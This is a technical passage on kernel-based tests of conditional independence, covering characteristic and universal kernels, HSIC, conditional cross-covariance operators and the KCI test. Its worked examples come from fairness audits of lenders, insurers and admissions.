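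A kernel is characteristic if any two different distributions have different embeddings. Muandet and colleagues list the Gaussian, Laplacian and Matérn kernels among those that are characteristic for real-valued data. The distance between two embeddings, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, then is zero only if the distributions are equal. Sheng and Sriperumbudur (2019), in *On Distance and Kernel Measures of Conditional Independence*, give its square in terms of kernel values:

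‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = E k(X, X′) + E k(W, W′) − 2 E k(X, W),

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and W and W′ are independent draws from Q. The first two terms measure how alike two members of the same group are, and the last how alike two members of different groups are.

For the two groups of credit scores, the difference between two independent scores is normal with some variance v, and the expected value of a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 is 1/√(1 + v). The variance v is 2 within the first group, 8 within the second, and 5 across the groups. The squared distance is therefore 0.577 + 0.333 − 2 × 0.408, or about 0.094.

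For yes-or-no decisions, the natural kernel is 1 if two labels are equal and 0 otherwise. Its feature vector has one entry per label, so the embedding is simply the list of label probabilities. If a classifier gives positive predictions to 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another, the embeddings are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance is

0.1² + 0.1² = 2(0.1)² = 0.02.

The formula with kernel values gives the same result. Two members of the first group receive the same prediction with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, two members of the second with probability 0.5, and one member of each with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The squared distance is therefore 0.52 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.02. Whether 0.02 is large depends on the sample size. With 100 people in each group and a true rate of 50 percent in both, the squared distance between the sample embeddings would still average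 0.01.

Even with a characteristic kernel, some differences are too small to detect in practice. When a kernel depends only on x − x′, Muandet and colleagues express the inner product of two embeddings through frequencies. For the distance, this gives

‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = ∫ |c_P(ω) − c_Q(ω)|² dΛ(ω),

where c_P(ω) = E exp(iωX) is the characteristic function of P and Λ assigns a weight to each frequency ω. Low frequencies correspond to broad differences between the distributions, and high frequencies to fine ripples. The kernel is characteristic if Λ puts weight on the whole range of frequencies. The sinc kernel, sin(x − x′)/(x − x′), puts none above 1 and is not characteristic. The Gaussian kernel puts some weight everywhere, but its density falls off like exp(−σ²ω²/2). At ω = 5/σ this is about four millionths of the density at zero. A difference confined to such frequencies produces a positive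 distance that no realistic sample would reveal, which is one reason why the bandwidth matters so much.

### Universal kernels

Testing conditional independence also requires a rich enough set of functions of Z. A kernel is L²-universal if its RKHS is dense in L²(P), so that functions in the RKHS can approximate any function of finite variance arbitrarily closely in mean square. He and colleagues use this property to justify the KCI test. If the kernels on X, A and Z are all L²-universal, the population value of their statistic is zero exactly when X ⊥ A | Z.

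Universality is a stronger condition than being characteristic. *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and Lanckriet, 2010) explains the difference using signed measures, which may assign negative mass to some outcomes. For bounded kernels whose functions are continuous and vanish at infinity, universality (the ability to approximate all such functions) means that different finite signed measures always have different embeddings. A characteristic kernel only has to separate probability distributions, which all have total mass 1.

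A kernel can be characteristic without being universal. For example, if sex is coded as +1 or −1, the linear kernel is 1 for equal labels and −1 for unequal ones. If a proportion p of people have the label +1, the embedding is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This determines p, so the kernel is characteristic. It is not universal, because every function in its RKHS has the form f(a) = ca, which takes opposite values at the two labels and so cannot closely approximate the constant function 1.

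Adding the constants to the RKHS closes this gap, so the theorem behind the test, as Ritov and colleagues state it, requires only that the RKHS of Z plus the constants be dense in L²(P_Z). The distinction doesn't matter for many kernels. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that the two properties coincide on ℝᵈ for continuous kernels that depend only on x − x′ and vanish at infinity, such as the Gaussian.

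With unbounded kernels, both properties can be defined only for distributions or measures that have an embedding. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, approximation in mean square and in mean absolute error are then equivalent, as with bounded kernels. The exponential kernel is universal in this sense, but this does not help the auditor with the standardized normal premium, because the premium's distribution has no embedding under that kernel.

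### Kernels on several variables

The theorem concerns X, Z and A together, so it needs a kernel that compares whole records. The usual choice is the product

k((x, z, a), (x′, z′, a′)) = k_X(x, x′) k_Z(z, z′) k_A(a, a′),

which with Gaussian factors is large only if two records are similar in all three respects. Products f(x)h(z)g(a) generate its RKHS. Besides the density condition on Z, the theorem requires this product kernel to be characteristic on the joint space, meaning that it separates any two joint distributions of the three variables.

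Testing unconditional independence of two variables requires a weaker condition. *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton, 2015) shows that, for a class of kernels that includes the Gaussian, it is enough for k_X and k_A each to be characteristic. *Characteristic and Universal Tensor Product Kernels* (Szabó and Sriperumbudur, 2017) extends this result to all bounded characteristic kernels under a mild condition on the spaces, even when the product kernel is not characteristic.

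An example by Gretton shows that both kernels must be characteristic. Let the points (X, A) lie uniformly on a circle around the origin, with a characteristic kernel for X and a linear kernel for A. At any given X, A is equally likely to be positive or negative, with the same magnitude. Its mean given X is zero, so cov(f(X), A) = 0 for every f. The test therefore detects no dependence, although X determines A up to its sign.

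With three variables, characteristic factors are no longer enough. Let U be a fair coin coded ±1, let V = U, and let W be a separate fair coin, with the ±1 kernel for each. The corresponding measure of joint independence is the square of

E[UVW] − E U · E V · E W.

Since UV = 1, the first term is E W = 0. The second term is also zero, so the measure is zero even though U and V are identical. Szabó and Sriperumbudur prove that the measure can fail to detect dependence in this way even if two of the three kernels are universal and the third is only characteristic.

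Their positive results identify kernels that are safe for the auditor to use. If the factors are continuous, bounded and depend only on the difference between their inputs, as Gaussian kernels do, the product is characteristic exactly when each factor is characteristic. More generally, for bounded kernels whose functions are continuous and vanish at infinity, the product is characteristic exactly when each factor is universal. Gaussian kernels for premium, risk and minority share meet this requirement. So do Gaussian kernels for premium and risk combined with the equal-label kernel for race, because the equal-label kernel is universal on a finite set of labels.

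The requirement is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the auditor uses Gaussian kernels for X and Z but the ±1 kernel for sex, A. If A takes each value with probability 1/2, independently of X and Z, then E[f(X)h(Z)A] is zero for all f and h, whatever the joint distribution of X and Z, so the product kernel is not characteristic. The theorem's conclusion still holds because any function of a two-valued A is a constant plus a multiple of A, and constants do not affect covariances.

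This exception does not hold with three groups. Suppose an auditor codes three equally large racial groups as 1, 2 and 3 and uses a linear kernel. If the groups' approval rates at every value of Z are 60, 40 and 60 percent, the covariance between approval and the code is zero, although the equal-label kernel would detect the difference.

Some audited outputs, such as rankings, are neither numbers nor simple labels. *Testing Conditional Independence via the Spectral Generalized Covariance Measure* (2025) constructs kernels for such data by mapping each object into a space that already has a characteristic kernel. The resulting kernel is characteristic if the map is one-to-one and satisfies a technical measurability condition. For example, a ranking can be mapped to a list of which item ranks higher in each pair. This list determines the ranking, so a Gaussian kernel on the lists is characteristic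 for rankings. Rounding premiums to the nearest hundred dollars is not one-to-one, and any kernel on the rounded premiums would miss a surcharge of a few dollars that never changes them.

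## Conditional independence as a zero operator

Two variables are independent exactly when every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other. A single operator between two RKHSs captures the covariances of all pairs of functions in them, so an auditor can check whether that operator is zero instead of checking infinitely many pairs. Conditional independence has a similar operator, but it is harder to define because the usual formula contains an inverse that may not exist. It also needs one addition, because disparities in opposite directions at different values of the conditioning variable Z can otherwise cancel.

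### The cross-covariance operator

As before, the cross-covariance operator Σ_XA satisfies

⟨f, Σ_XA g⟩ = cov(f(X), g(A)) for all f and g in the two RKHSs.

Choosing f = k_X(x, ·) gives (Σ_XA g)(x) = cov(k_X(x, X), g(A)). If g rises with a zip code's minority share, this value is positive when premiums close to x tend to occur in zip codes with large minority shares.

The operator is also an average of outer products of centred features,

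Σ_XA = E[(φ(X) − μ_X) ⊗ (φ(A) − μ_A)],

where u ⊗ v is the operator that sends g to ⟨v, g⟩u. With finitely many features, this is the ordinary covariance matrix between the features of X and those of A. Suppose a bank approves 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another group of the same size. With the equal-label kernel for both variables, the entries of the matrix are P(X = x, A = a) − P(X = x)P(A = a). For approved members of the first group this is 0.30 − 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the other three entries are −0.025, −0.025 and 0.025.

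The squared Hilbert–Schmidt norm of Σ_XA is the sum of the squared entries, here 4 × 0.025² = 0.0025. This number is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Sheng and Sriperumbudur write it in terms of kernel values, with (X′, A′) an independent copy of (X, A):

HSIC = E[k_X(X, X′) k_A(A, A′)] + E k_X(X, X′) E k_A(A, A′) − 2 E[E[k_X(X, X′) | X] E[k_A(A, A′) | A]].

For the bank, the first term is the probability that two random applicants match in both decision and group, 0.255. The second is the probability that they match in decision times the probability that they match in group, 0.505 × 0.5 = 0.2525. The third term subtracts twice 0.2525, so the total is again 0.0025. HSIC is positive because two applicants from the same group receive the same decision slightly more often than two from different groups.

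If X and A are independent, all the covariances are zero and so is the operator. The converse holds if both kernels are characteristic, and the proof takes two steps. Suppose Σ_XA = 0 and fix a function g. Each set B of premiums is given the mass E[1_B(X)(g(A) − E g(A))], where 1_B(X) is 1 if X lies in B and 0 otherwise. Some sets may have negative mass, but the total is zero, so these masses are a multiple of the difference between two probability distributions. The embedding of the masses is Σ_XA g, which is zero, so the two distributions have the same embedding. Because k_X is characteristic, the distributions are equal, and every B has mass zero.

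The second step fixes B and treats P(X ∈ B, A ∈ D) − P(X ∈ B)P(A ∈ D) as the mass of a set D of minority shares. The total mass is again zero, and by the first step the embedding is zero too. Because k_A is characteristic, the mass is zero for every D, which is the definition of independence. The argument involves only masses with total zero, so Gretton's condition, a characteristic kernel on each variable, is enough here even if the product kernel is not characteristic.

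Like the Gaussian kernel, the kernel ½(|s| + |s′| − |s − s′|) meets this condition, according to *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026). With this kernel, HSIC is a constant multiple of the distance covariance, which statisticians developed separately using average distances between observations.

### Removing what Z explains

For ordinary numbers, the partial covariance of X and A given Z is

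cov(X, A) − cov(X, Z) cov(Z, A) / var(Z).

Suppose premium, minority share and risk all have variance 1, and the covariances are 0.6 between premium and risk, 0.5 between minority share and risk, and 0.3 between premium and minority share. The partial covariance is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so linear dependence on risk accounts for the whole covariance of premium and minority share. The conditional cross-covariance operator has the same form, with operators in place of numbers:

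Σ_XA|Z = Σ_XA − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁻¹ Σ_ZA.

In their 2003 report, Fukumizu and colleagues showed that this operator gives the average conditional covariance,

⟨f, Σ_XA|Z g⟩ = E[cov(f(X), g(A) | Z)].

The derivation rests on the fact that Σ_ZZ⁻¹Σ_ZA performs a regression. Let m_g(z) = E[g(A) | Z = z] be the best prediction of g(A) from Z. The error g(A) − m_g(Z) averages to zero at every value of Z, so it is uncorrelated with every function h(Z). Therefore cov(h(Z), g(A)) = cov(h(Z), m_g(Z)) for all h, or in operator form,

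Σ_ZA g = Σ_ZZ m_g.

If Σ_ZZ has an inverse and m_g belongs to the RKHS of Z, then Σ_ZZ⁻¹Σ_ZA g = m_g. The subtracted term is then ⟨f, Σ_XZ m_g⟩ = cov(f(X), m_g(Z)), which by the same argument equals cov(m_f(Z), m_g(Z)). What remains is

cov(f(X), g(A)) − cov(m_f(Z), m_g(Z)).

The covariance of f(X) and g(A) is their average covariance within values of Z plus the covariance of their conditional means given Z. Subtracting the second term leaves the first, E[cov(f(X), g(A) | Z)].

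### The trouble with the inverse

Both conditions in this derivation can fail. In an infinite-dimensional RKHS, the eigenvalues of Σ_ZZ have a finite sum, so they shrink towards zero. The inverse therefore multiplies some components by very large factors, and it exists only for functions whose components shrink fast enough. If the eigenvalues were 1/j², the inverse would multiply the hundredth component by 10,000 and turn an error of 0.001 in that component into one of 10.

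The prediction m_g may also lie outside the RKHS. With a Gaussian kernel, every function in the RKHS is smooth. If the average minority share jumps at some level of risk, m_g has a step there, so it lies outside the RKHS. *Kernel Integrated R²* (2026) uses a weaker condition from work by Klebanov and colleagues, which requires only that some function in the RKHS has the same covariance as m_g with every h. This lets m_g differ from a function in the RKHS by a constant, but it still excludes the step.

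Fukumizu, Bach and Jordan (2009), in *Kernel Dimension Reduction in Regression*, call the formula with the inverse "an abuse of notation" and replace it with a factorization due to Baker. For numbers, a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Similarly, every cross-covariance operator has the form

Σ_XA = Σ_XX^(1/2) V_XA Σ_AA^(1/2),

where V_XA plays the part of the correlation and has an operator norm of at most 1. The conditional operator becomes

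Σ_XA|Z = Σ_XX^(1/2) (V_XA − V_XZ V_ZA) Σ_AA^(1/2),

which exists whether or not Σ_ZZ has an inverse.

They also prove that for X = A this operator measures the error of the best prediction from Z:

⟨g, Σ_AA|Z g⟩ = inf Var(g(A) − h(Z)), over all h in the RKHS of Z.

The infimum is the greatest lower bound of the errors, and no single h has to reach it. If the RKHS plus the constants is dense in L²(P_Z), functions in that space can approximate the step arbitrarily closely, and the infimum is E[Var(g(A) | Z)]. The same reasoning applied to covariances gives the identity for Σ_XA|Z. Density is therefore enough, and the 2003 report's much stronger assumption that every m_f and m_g belongs to the RKHS is unnecessary.

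The norm of the operator V can also be used to measure dependence. Fukumizu and colleagues proved in their 2008 paper that the squared Hilbert–Schmidt norm of V_XA depends only on the probabilities if the kernels are rich enough, unlike HSIC, which doubles when k_X is doubled. For the bank, this squared norm is the sum over x and a of (P(x, a) − P(x)P(a))² / (P(x)P(a)), about 0.0101. In one of their simulations, they made two independent variables dependent by rotating them through a small angle, and drew 100 samples of 200 points. At 9 degrees, a permutation test based on HSIC missed the dependence in 63 samples, and tests based on V missed it in at most one. Much of that difference came from the bandwidth, because HSIC also missed only one sample when they chose its bandwidth by their own method. One drawback of V is that its norm can be infinite, for example when a continuous output is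 a one-to-one function of A.

### Conditional mean embeddings

Another way to avoid the inverse is to estimate the predictions directly. The conditional mean embedding of A given Z is the average feature of A at each value of Z,

μ_A|Z(z) = E[φ(A) | Z = z], so that ⟨μ_A|Z(z), g⟩ = E[g(A) | Z = z].

With the equal-label kernel, the average of the group variable's kernel features given Z = z is the list of group shares among people with Z = z. The definition does not require these averages, as functions of z, to belong to the RKHS of Z, so they can be step functions.

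The conditional mean embedding μ_A|Z minimizes E‖φ(A) − F(Z)‖² over all functions F of Z, so finding it amounts to regressing the feature vector φ(A) on Z. This one regression predicts g(A) for every g in the RKHS, because the prediction at Z = z is the inner product of g with μ_A|Z(z). An auditor who learns μ_A|Z from data still has to assume that it varies smoothly enough with Z.

Subtracting the predictions leaves the residuals φ(X) − μ_X|Z(Z) and φ(A) − μ_A|Z(Z). Their covariance at a single value of Z is the operator

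C(z) = E[(φ(X) − μ_X|Z(z)) ⊗ (φ(A) − μ_A|Z(z)) | Z = z].

The squared norm of C(z) is the HSIC of X and A among people with Z = z. If k_X and k_A are characteristic, X ⊥ A | Z holds exactly when C(z) = 0 for almost every z. The average E C(Z) is Σ_XA|Z, which can be zero even when X and A are dependent given Z, because C(z) can cancel across values of z.

### A classifier that defeats the average

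Suppose a lender has two branches and customers from two groups. Let A (the group) and Z (the branch) be independent fair coins with values +1 and −1, and let the decision be X = AZ, where +1 means approval. At branch +1 the lender approves everyone in group +1 and nobody in group −1, and at branch −1 it does the opposite.

The conditional covariance of X and A is +1 at the first branch and −1 at the second, so its average is zero. The average is zero for any choice of kernels for X and A, because any function of a two-valued variable is a constant plus a multiple of that variable, so cov(f(X), g(A) | Z = z) equals some constant times z. The operator Σ_XA|Z is therefore zero, even though the group completely determines the decision within each branch. Demographic parity also holds, because the lender approves half of each group overall.

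The 2003 report of Fukumizu and colleagues states exactly what follows from Σ_XA|Z = 0 when the product of k_X and k_A is characteristic:

P_XA = E[P_X|Z ⊗ P_A|Z].

In words, the pairs (X, A) are distributed as if we drew X and A separately at each value of Z and then discarded Z. For the lender, both sides give probability 1/4 to each of the four pairs.

Ritov and colleagues think disparities rarely cancel exactly in practice, which seems right. Partial cancellation is more common. In the Berkeley admissions table, men had the higher admission rate in departments C and E, and women had the higher rate in the other four. When departments are weighted by their number of applicants, the covariances between sex and admission in C and E offset about two-fifths of those in the other four. An average covariance would therefore understate how much men's and women's chances of admission differed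 within departments.

The remedy is to weight the covariances before averaging them. With the weight w(Z) = Z, the lender's average becomes E[Z × Z] = 1. Including Z with X supplies such weights automatically, because w(Z) is a constant once Z is known:

cov(f(X)w(Z), g(A) | Z) = w(Z) cov(f(X), g(A) | Z).

The operator for the pair (X, Z), written Σ_(X,Z)A|Z, uses the product kernel k_X k_Z and so covers all products f(X)w(Z). Sheng and Sriperumbudur derive its squared norm:

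‖Σ_(X,Z)A|Z‖² = E[k_Z(Z, Z′) ⟨C(Z), C(Z′)⟩],

where Z′ is an independent copy of Z. If the auditor uses the ±1 kernel for the lender's X and A, the inner product ⟨C(z), C(z′)⟩ is zz′. A Gaussian kernel on Z with σ = 1 equals 1 for two customers of the same branch and e⁻², about 0.135, for customers of different branches. The squared norm is (1 − 0.135)/2, or about 0.43. If k_Z were constant, the two kinds of pairs would cancel and the norm would be zero again.

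Squaring before averaging would also prevent cancellation. For the lender, E‖C(Z)‖² = 1. But this measure requires estimating C(z) separately at each z, which involves estimating conditional densities when Z is continuous. The norm of Σ_(X,Z)A|Z has a simpler estimator built from averages over the whole sample. Sheng and Sriperumbudur prove that as the bandwidth of a suitably rescaled k_Z shrinks to zero, the squared norm tends to an average of ‖C(Z)‖² weighted towards values of Z where the density is high.

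### The theorem and its proof

The 2008 paper of Fukumizu and colleagues contains the theorem on which the test rests. It assumes that

- the expected kernel values E k_X(X, X), E k_A(A, A) and E k_Z(Z, Z) are finite, as is the corresponding expectation for the product k_X k_Z;
- the product kernel k_X k_Z k_A is characteristic;
- the RKHS of Z plus the constants is dense in L²(P_Z).

Then Σ_(X,Z)A|Z = 0 if and only if X ⊥ A | Z.

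The proof begins with the identity for conditional covariances, applied to the pair (X, Z). For all f, w and g in the RKHSs of X, Z and A,

⟨f w, Σ_(X,Z)A|Z g⟩ = E[w(Z) cov(f(X), g(A) | Z)].

If X ⊥ A | Z, every conditional covariance on the right is zero, so every inner product on the left is zero. Since the products f w generate the RKHS of (X, Z), the operator is also zero.

For the converse, suppose the operator is zero. Writing out the conditional covariance gives

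E[f(X) w(Z) g(A)] = E[w(Z) E[f(X) | Z] E[g(A) | Z]] for all f, w and g.

The left side is the expectation of f w g under P, the true distribution of (X, Z, A). The right side is its expectation under Q, the distribution obtained by drawing Z as before and then drawing X and A independently, each from its distribution given Z. Since the products f w g generate the joint RKHS of the three variables, P and Q have the same embedding. The product kernel is characteristic, so P = Q. X and A are conditionally independent given Z under Q by construction, so they are also conditionally independent given Z under P.

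For the lender, P gives probability 1/4 to each of the four triples with x = az, while Q gives probability 1/8 to each of the eight possible triples. P and Q differ, so Σ_(X,Z)A|Z cannot be zero. The smaller operator Σ_XA|Z is zero because it compares P and Q only after discarding Z, and without Z they are the same.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

If the expected kernel values are infinite, the operators may not exist.

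If the density assumption fails, the operator can be nonzero even though conditional independence holds. The theorem uses k_Z both to predict from Z and to weight values of Z. Suppose an auditor uses a linear kernel on Z for the predictions and Gaussian kernels for everything else. In the earlier example, where X and A each equal Z² plus independent noise, the residuals then still contain Z², so the operator is nonzero and more data makes a false alarm more likely.

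With bounded kernels, the density assumption follows from the assumption that the product kernel is characteristic. If the product kernel is characteristic, k_Z must be too, since two different distributions of Z with the same embedding would lead to two different joint distributions with the same embedding. *Testing Conditional Independence via the Spectral Generalized Covariance Measure* restates the known result that the RKHS of a bounded characteristic kernel plus the constants is dense in L²(P) for every distribution P.

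If the product kernel is not characteristic, the operator can be zero despite conditional dependence. For example, if two groups' credit scores X differ only in spread at each value of Z, a linear kernel on X does not detect the difference.

A poorly chosen kernel on Z can hide even total dependence. Let X = A, let Z be an independent fair coin with values ±1, and use the kernel zz′ for Z. The conditional covariance of X and A is 1 at both values of Z. But every weight in the RKHS of Z has the form w(z) = cz, which averages to zero, so the operator is zero. With the kernel 1 + zz′, the RKHS also contains constant weights, and the operator detects both this dependence and the lender's.

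This example also shows a gap in a shorter proof that Ritov and colleagues sketch. They argue that if E[w(Z) cov(f(X), g(A) | Z)] = 0 for every w in the RKHS of Z, then the conditional covariance must be zero by density. In the example, the RKHS plus the constants contains every function of Z, yet the conditional covariance is 1. The shorter proof works if the RKHS is dense without the constants. Otherwise, the proof has to use the assumption that the product kernel is characteristic.

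An auditor may attach Z to A instead of to X, or to both, as Zhang and colleagues note. For problems with three or more variables besides Z, *A Kernel-Based Test for Multi-Way Conditional Independence* (2026) uses conditional cross-covariance operators with and without the added Z.

### Daudin's criterion and three test functions

Daudin's criterion expresses the same condition without kernels. For a function f of X and Z with finite variance, let

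f̃(X, Z) = f(X, Z) − E[f(X, Z) | Z]

be its residual, and define g̃(A, Z) in the same way. In this notation, X ⊥ A | Z holds if and only if E[f̃ g̃] = 0 for all f and g.

One direction is immediate, since conditional independence makes the residuals uncorrelated at every value of Z. For the other, let f be 1 when X ∈ B and Z ∈ S and 0 otherwise, and let g be 1 when A ∈ D and 0 otherwise. Then

E[f̃ g̃] = E[1_S(Z) (P(X ∈ B, A ∈ D | Z) − P(X ∈ B | Z) P(A ∈ D | Z))].

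If this is zero for every set S of values of Z, the expression in the inner brackets must be zero for almost every value of Z. That holds for all B and D, so X and A are conditionally independent given Z.

The function g in this argument depends on A alone, so Z needs to be attached to only one of the two variables. Residuals are also needed on only one side, because a residual f̃ is uncorrelated with every function of Z, and replacing g̃ with g therefore does not change E[f̃ g̃]. Zhang and colleagues list these variants among Daudin's equivalent conditions. They add that restricting f and g to the RKHSs of (X, Z) and A turns the criterion into the operator theorem, with the advantage that these spaces can be much smaller than L².

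He and colleagues give the weight a function of its own. They prove that X ⊥ A | Z holds if and only if

E[w(Z) (f(X) − E[f(X) | Z]) (g(A) − E[g(A) | Z])] = 0

for all square-integrable f, g and w. In the insurance audit, f might indicate premiums above $500, g minority shares above one half, and w zip codes with high accident risk. The expectation then shows whether, among high-risk zip codes, expensive premiums and large minority shares occur together more often than risk explains. The proof again uses indicator functions, first to isolate any set of values of Z and then to show that the conditional covariance vanishes there.

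With kernels, the three functions lead to the operator E[C(Z) ⊗ φ(Z)]. Its squared norm, E[k_Z(Z, Z′) ⟨C(Z), C(Z′)⟩], equals that of Σ_(X,Z)A|Z, but the new form simplifies the regressions. Zhang and colleagues predict the joint features of X and Z from Z, which includes needlessly predicting φ(Z) from Z. In the form of He and colleagues, the auditor predicts only φ(X) and φ(A) from Z, then multiplies by φ(Z).

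Simpler measures correspond to fixed choices of the three functions. With f(x) = x, g(a) = a and w(z) = 1, the expectation is the average covariance of the ordinary residuals, the basis of Shah and Peters' generalised covariance measure. This average is zero for the lender with two branches. A weighted version by Scheidegger and colleagues allows other choices of w, and w(z) = z gives a value of 1 for the same lender. The user has to choose w for the weighted version, whereas the operator covers every w in the RKHS of Z at once.

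## From the operator to a test

An auditor with n records can only estimate the conditional cross-covariance operator, and the estimate is never exactly zero, even when X ⊥ A | Z holds. The KCI test of Zhang and colleagues measures the size of the estimate and compares it with the size that chance alone would produce. The calculation uses only inner products between records, which fit in n × n matrices even though the function spaces may have infinitely many dimensions.

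### The algorithm

1. Compute the matrices with entries k_X(xᵢ, xⱼ), k_A(aᵢ, aⱼ) and k_Z(zᵢ, zⱼ). Multiply the first and third entry by entry, which gives the kernel matrix of the pair (X, Z).
2. Centre the matrices for (X, Z), A and Z by replacing each K with HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n. This subtracts the average feature. Call the results K_XZ, K_A and K_Z.
3. Choose a small ε > 0 and compute the residual matrix R = ε(K_Z + εI)⁻¹.
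4. Compute the residual kernel matrices K_XZ|Z = R K_XZ R and K_A|Z = R K_A R.
5. Compute the statistic T = tr(K_XZ|Z K_A|Z)/n.
6. Estimate the distribution of T under the null hypothesis and read off the p-value.

The third step is a kernel ridge regression. To predict a list f of n values from Z, ridge regression looks for the function h in the RKHS of Z that minimizes

Σᵢ (fᵢ − h(zᵢ))² + ε‖h‖².

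The penalty ε‖h‖² keeps h from chasing every point. The fitted values turn out to be K_Z(K_Z + εI)⁻¹f, so the residuals are

f − K_Z(K_Z + εI)⁻¹f = ε(K_Z + εI)⁻¹f = Rf.

The matrix R does not depend on f, so one matrix inversion is enough for all features of X and A. If the rows of Φ are the features of the records, then K = ΦΦᵀ, and the residual features RΦ have the kernel matrix RΦ(RΦ)ᵀ = RKR. This is why R appears on both sides in the fourth step.

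Ridge regression also deals with the missing inverse of Σ_ZZ. R multiplies the component of f along an eigenvector of K_Z with eigenvalue λ by ε/(λ + ε). With ε = 0.001, a component with eigenvalue 1 shrinks to about a thousandth of its size, and one with eigenvalue 0.001 shrinks to half. For a Gaussian kernel, large eigenvalues generally correspond to broad trends in Z and small ones to fine variation. The regression therefore removes the trends and leaves most of the fine variation in the residuals, whereas the exact inverse would have magnified any error in that variation.

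For symmetric matrices, the trace of a product is the sum of the products of matching entries. The statistic is therefore

T = (1/n) Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ, where Wᵢⱼ = (K_XZ|Z)ᵢⱼ (K_A|Z)ᵢⱼ.

If two zip codes of similar risk both have higher premiums and more minority residents than their risk predicts, their entry in W is typically positive. If their premiums deviate in the same direction but their minority shares deviate in opposite directions, the entry is typically negative. With linear kernels on X and A and a constant kernel in place of k_Z in the first step, T is n times the squared covariance of the ordinary residuals.

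### The plug-in statistic

Ritov and colleagues describe a more literal estimate. They put sample averages into the formula for the operator, add λI to the estimate of Σ_ZZ so that it has an inverse, and take the squared Hilbert–Schmidt norm. Writing S = K_Z(K_Z + εI)⁻¹ for the matrix that produces fitted values, with ε = nλ, the result is

(1/n²) [tr(K_XZ K_A) − 2 tr(K_XZ S K_A) + tr(S K_XZ S K_A)].

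The printed formula has two slips: K_y stands where K_A belongs, and λ stands where their definition of the estimator gives nλ. Since all the matrices are symmetric, tr(K_XZ S K_A) equals tr(S K_XZ K_A), and the bracket factorizes. With I − S = R, the norm is

tr((I − S) K_XZ (I − S) K_A)/n² = tr(R K_XZ R K_A)/n².

This statistic residualizes only one side. It compares the residual features of (X, Z) with features of A that still contain whatever Z predicts. Moving R to the other side changes nothing, because tr(R K_XZ R K_A) = tr(K_XZ R K_A R). The KCI statistic, divided by n to put it on the same scale, is

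T/n = tr(R K_XZ R R K_A R)/n² = tr(R² K_XZ R² K_A)/n².

The only difference is that R² replaces R. In ordinary least squares, the residual matrix is a projection, so R² = R and residualizing one side gives the same covariance as residualizing both. With a ridge penalty, R² no longer equals R, and if R leaves a tenth of some pattern in the data, R² leaves a hundredth.

The earlier example, where X and A each equal Z² plus independent noise, illustrates the difference. Z² has variance 2. Suppose the regression leaves a tenth of Z² in the residuals, the kernels on X and A are linear, and the weight on Z is constant. The one-sided covariance is then off by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the two-sided covariance by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. After squaring, these errors contribute 0.04 and 0.0004.

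### Regression errors enter as a product

The same thing happens with any regression method. Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence*, work it out for the form of the operator that predicts only φ(X) and φ(A) from Z. Let U and V be the true residuals,

φ(X) = μ_X|Z(Z) + U and φ(A) = μ_A|Z(Z) + V,

and let the estimated conditional means be off by b_X(Z) and b_A(Z). If the auditor estimates these means on separate records, the errors are fixed functions as far as the test is concerned. The residuals that the auditor actually computes are U − b_X(Z) and V − b_A(Z), and the operator becomes

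E[(U − b_X) ⊗ φ(Z) ⊗ (V − b_A)].

Multiplying out gives four terms. If X ⊥ A | Z holds, the term with U and V is zero. The two mixed terms are zero as well, because U and V each average to zero at every value of Z. This leaves

E[b_X(Z) ⊗ φ(Z) ⊗ b_A(Z)].

If either regression is exact, the whole expression is zero, however bad the other regression is. If both are slightly wrong, two small errors multiply each other. For a one-sided statistic that leaves φ(X) as it is, the same steps give

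−E[μ_X|Z(Z) ⊗ φ(Z) ⊗ b_A(Z)],

in which the error b_A multiplies the entire predictable part of φ(X).

An earlier paper by Pogodin and others proposed such a one-sided measure, CIRCE, for training neural networks. The networks' features φ(X) change at every step, so repeatedly re-estimating their conditional mean takes a lot of computation. CIRCE's second weakness as a test is that the predictable part of φ(X) adds noise. In one simulation by Pogodin and colleagues, Z was a random point on a circle of radius 1, and X and A each equalled Z plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07 per coordinate. CIRCE kept to its 5 percent level only once the regression of A on Z had 1,000 training records. When X and A shared one coordinate of their noise, CIRCE's rate of missed dependence approached 90 percent as the training set grew, while the two-sided statistic's rate was close to zero.

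Residualizing both sides does not always work best, though. In another simulation with 40 variables in Z, CIRCE did best overall. Pogodin and colleagues suggest that CIRCE benefited from skipping the regression of X on Z, because X was much harder to predict from Z than A was. An auditor who knows much about how A depends on Z but little about how X does might also do better with CIRCE.

### The null distribution

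To see how T varies by chance, let wₜ be the outer product of the two residual features of record t, written out as one long vector. Then Wₛₜ is the inner product of wₛ and wₜ, and

T = ‖(1/√n) Σₜ wₜ‖².

Suppose for now that the auditor knows the conditional means exactly. Under the null hypothesis the wₜ are independent and average to zero, so by the central limit theorem their scaled sum is approximately normal in every direction. Along the eigenvectors of the covariance E[wwᵀ], the components of the sum are independent, with variances equal to the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The squared length is the sum of the squared components, so for large n the statistic has approximately the distribution of

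Σₖ λₖ zₖ²,

where the zₖ are independent standard normal variables. Each zₖ² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which makes this a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, with mean Σλₖ and variance 2Σλₖ².

If conditional independence fails, the average of w is the operator, which is not zero. T then grows in proportion to n while the rejection threshold converges, so with enough records the test detects any dependence that its kernels can represent.

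For a test of plain independence, the weights are just the products of an eigenvalue for X and an eigenvalue for A. It is tempting to use the same shortcut for the residuals, but this can go badly wrong. Take the earlier example X = ZN and A = ZM, with Z, N and M independent and standard normal. With linear kernels on X and A and a constant weight on Z there is only one λ, and it is

E[X²A²] = E[Z⁴] E[N²] E[M²] = 3.

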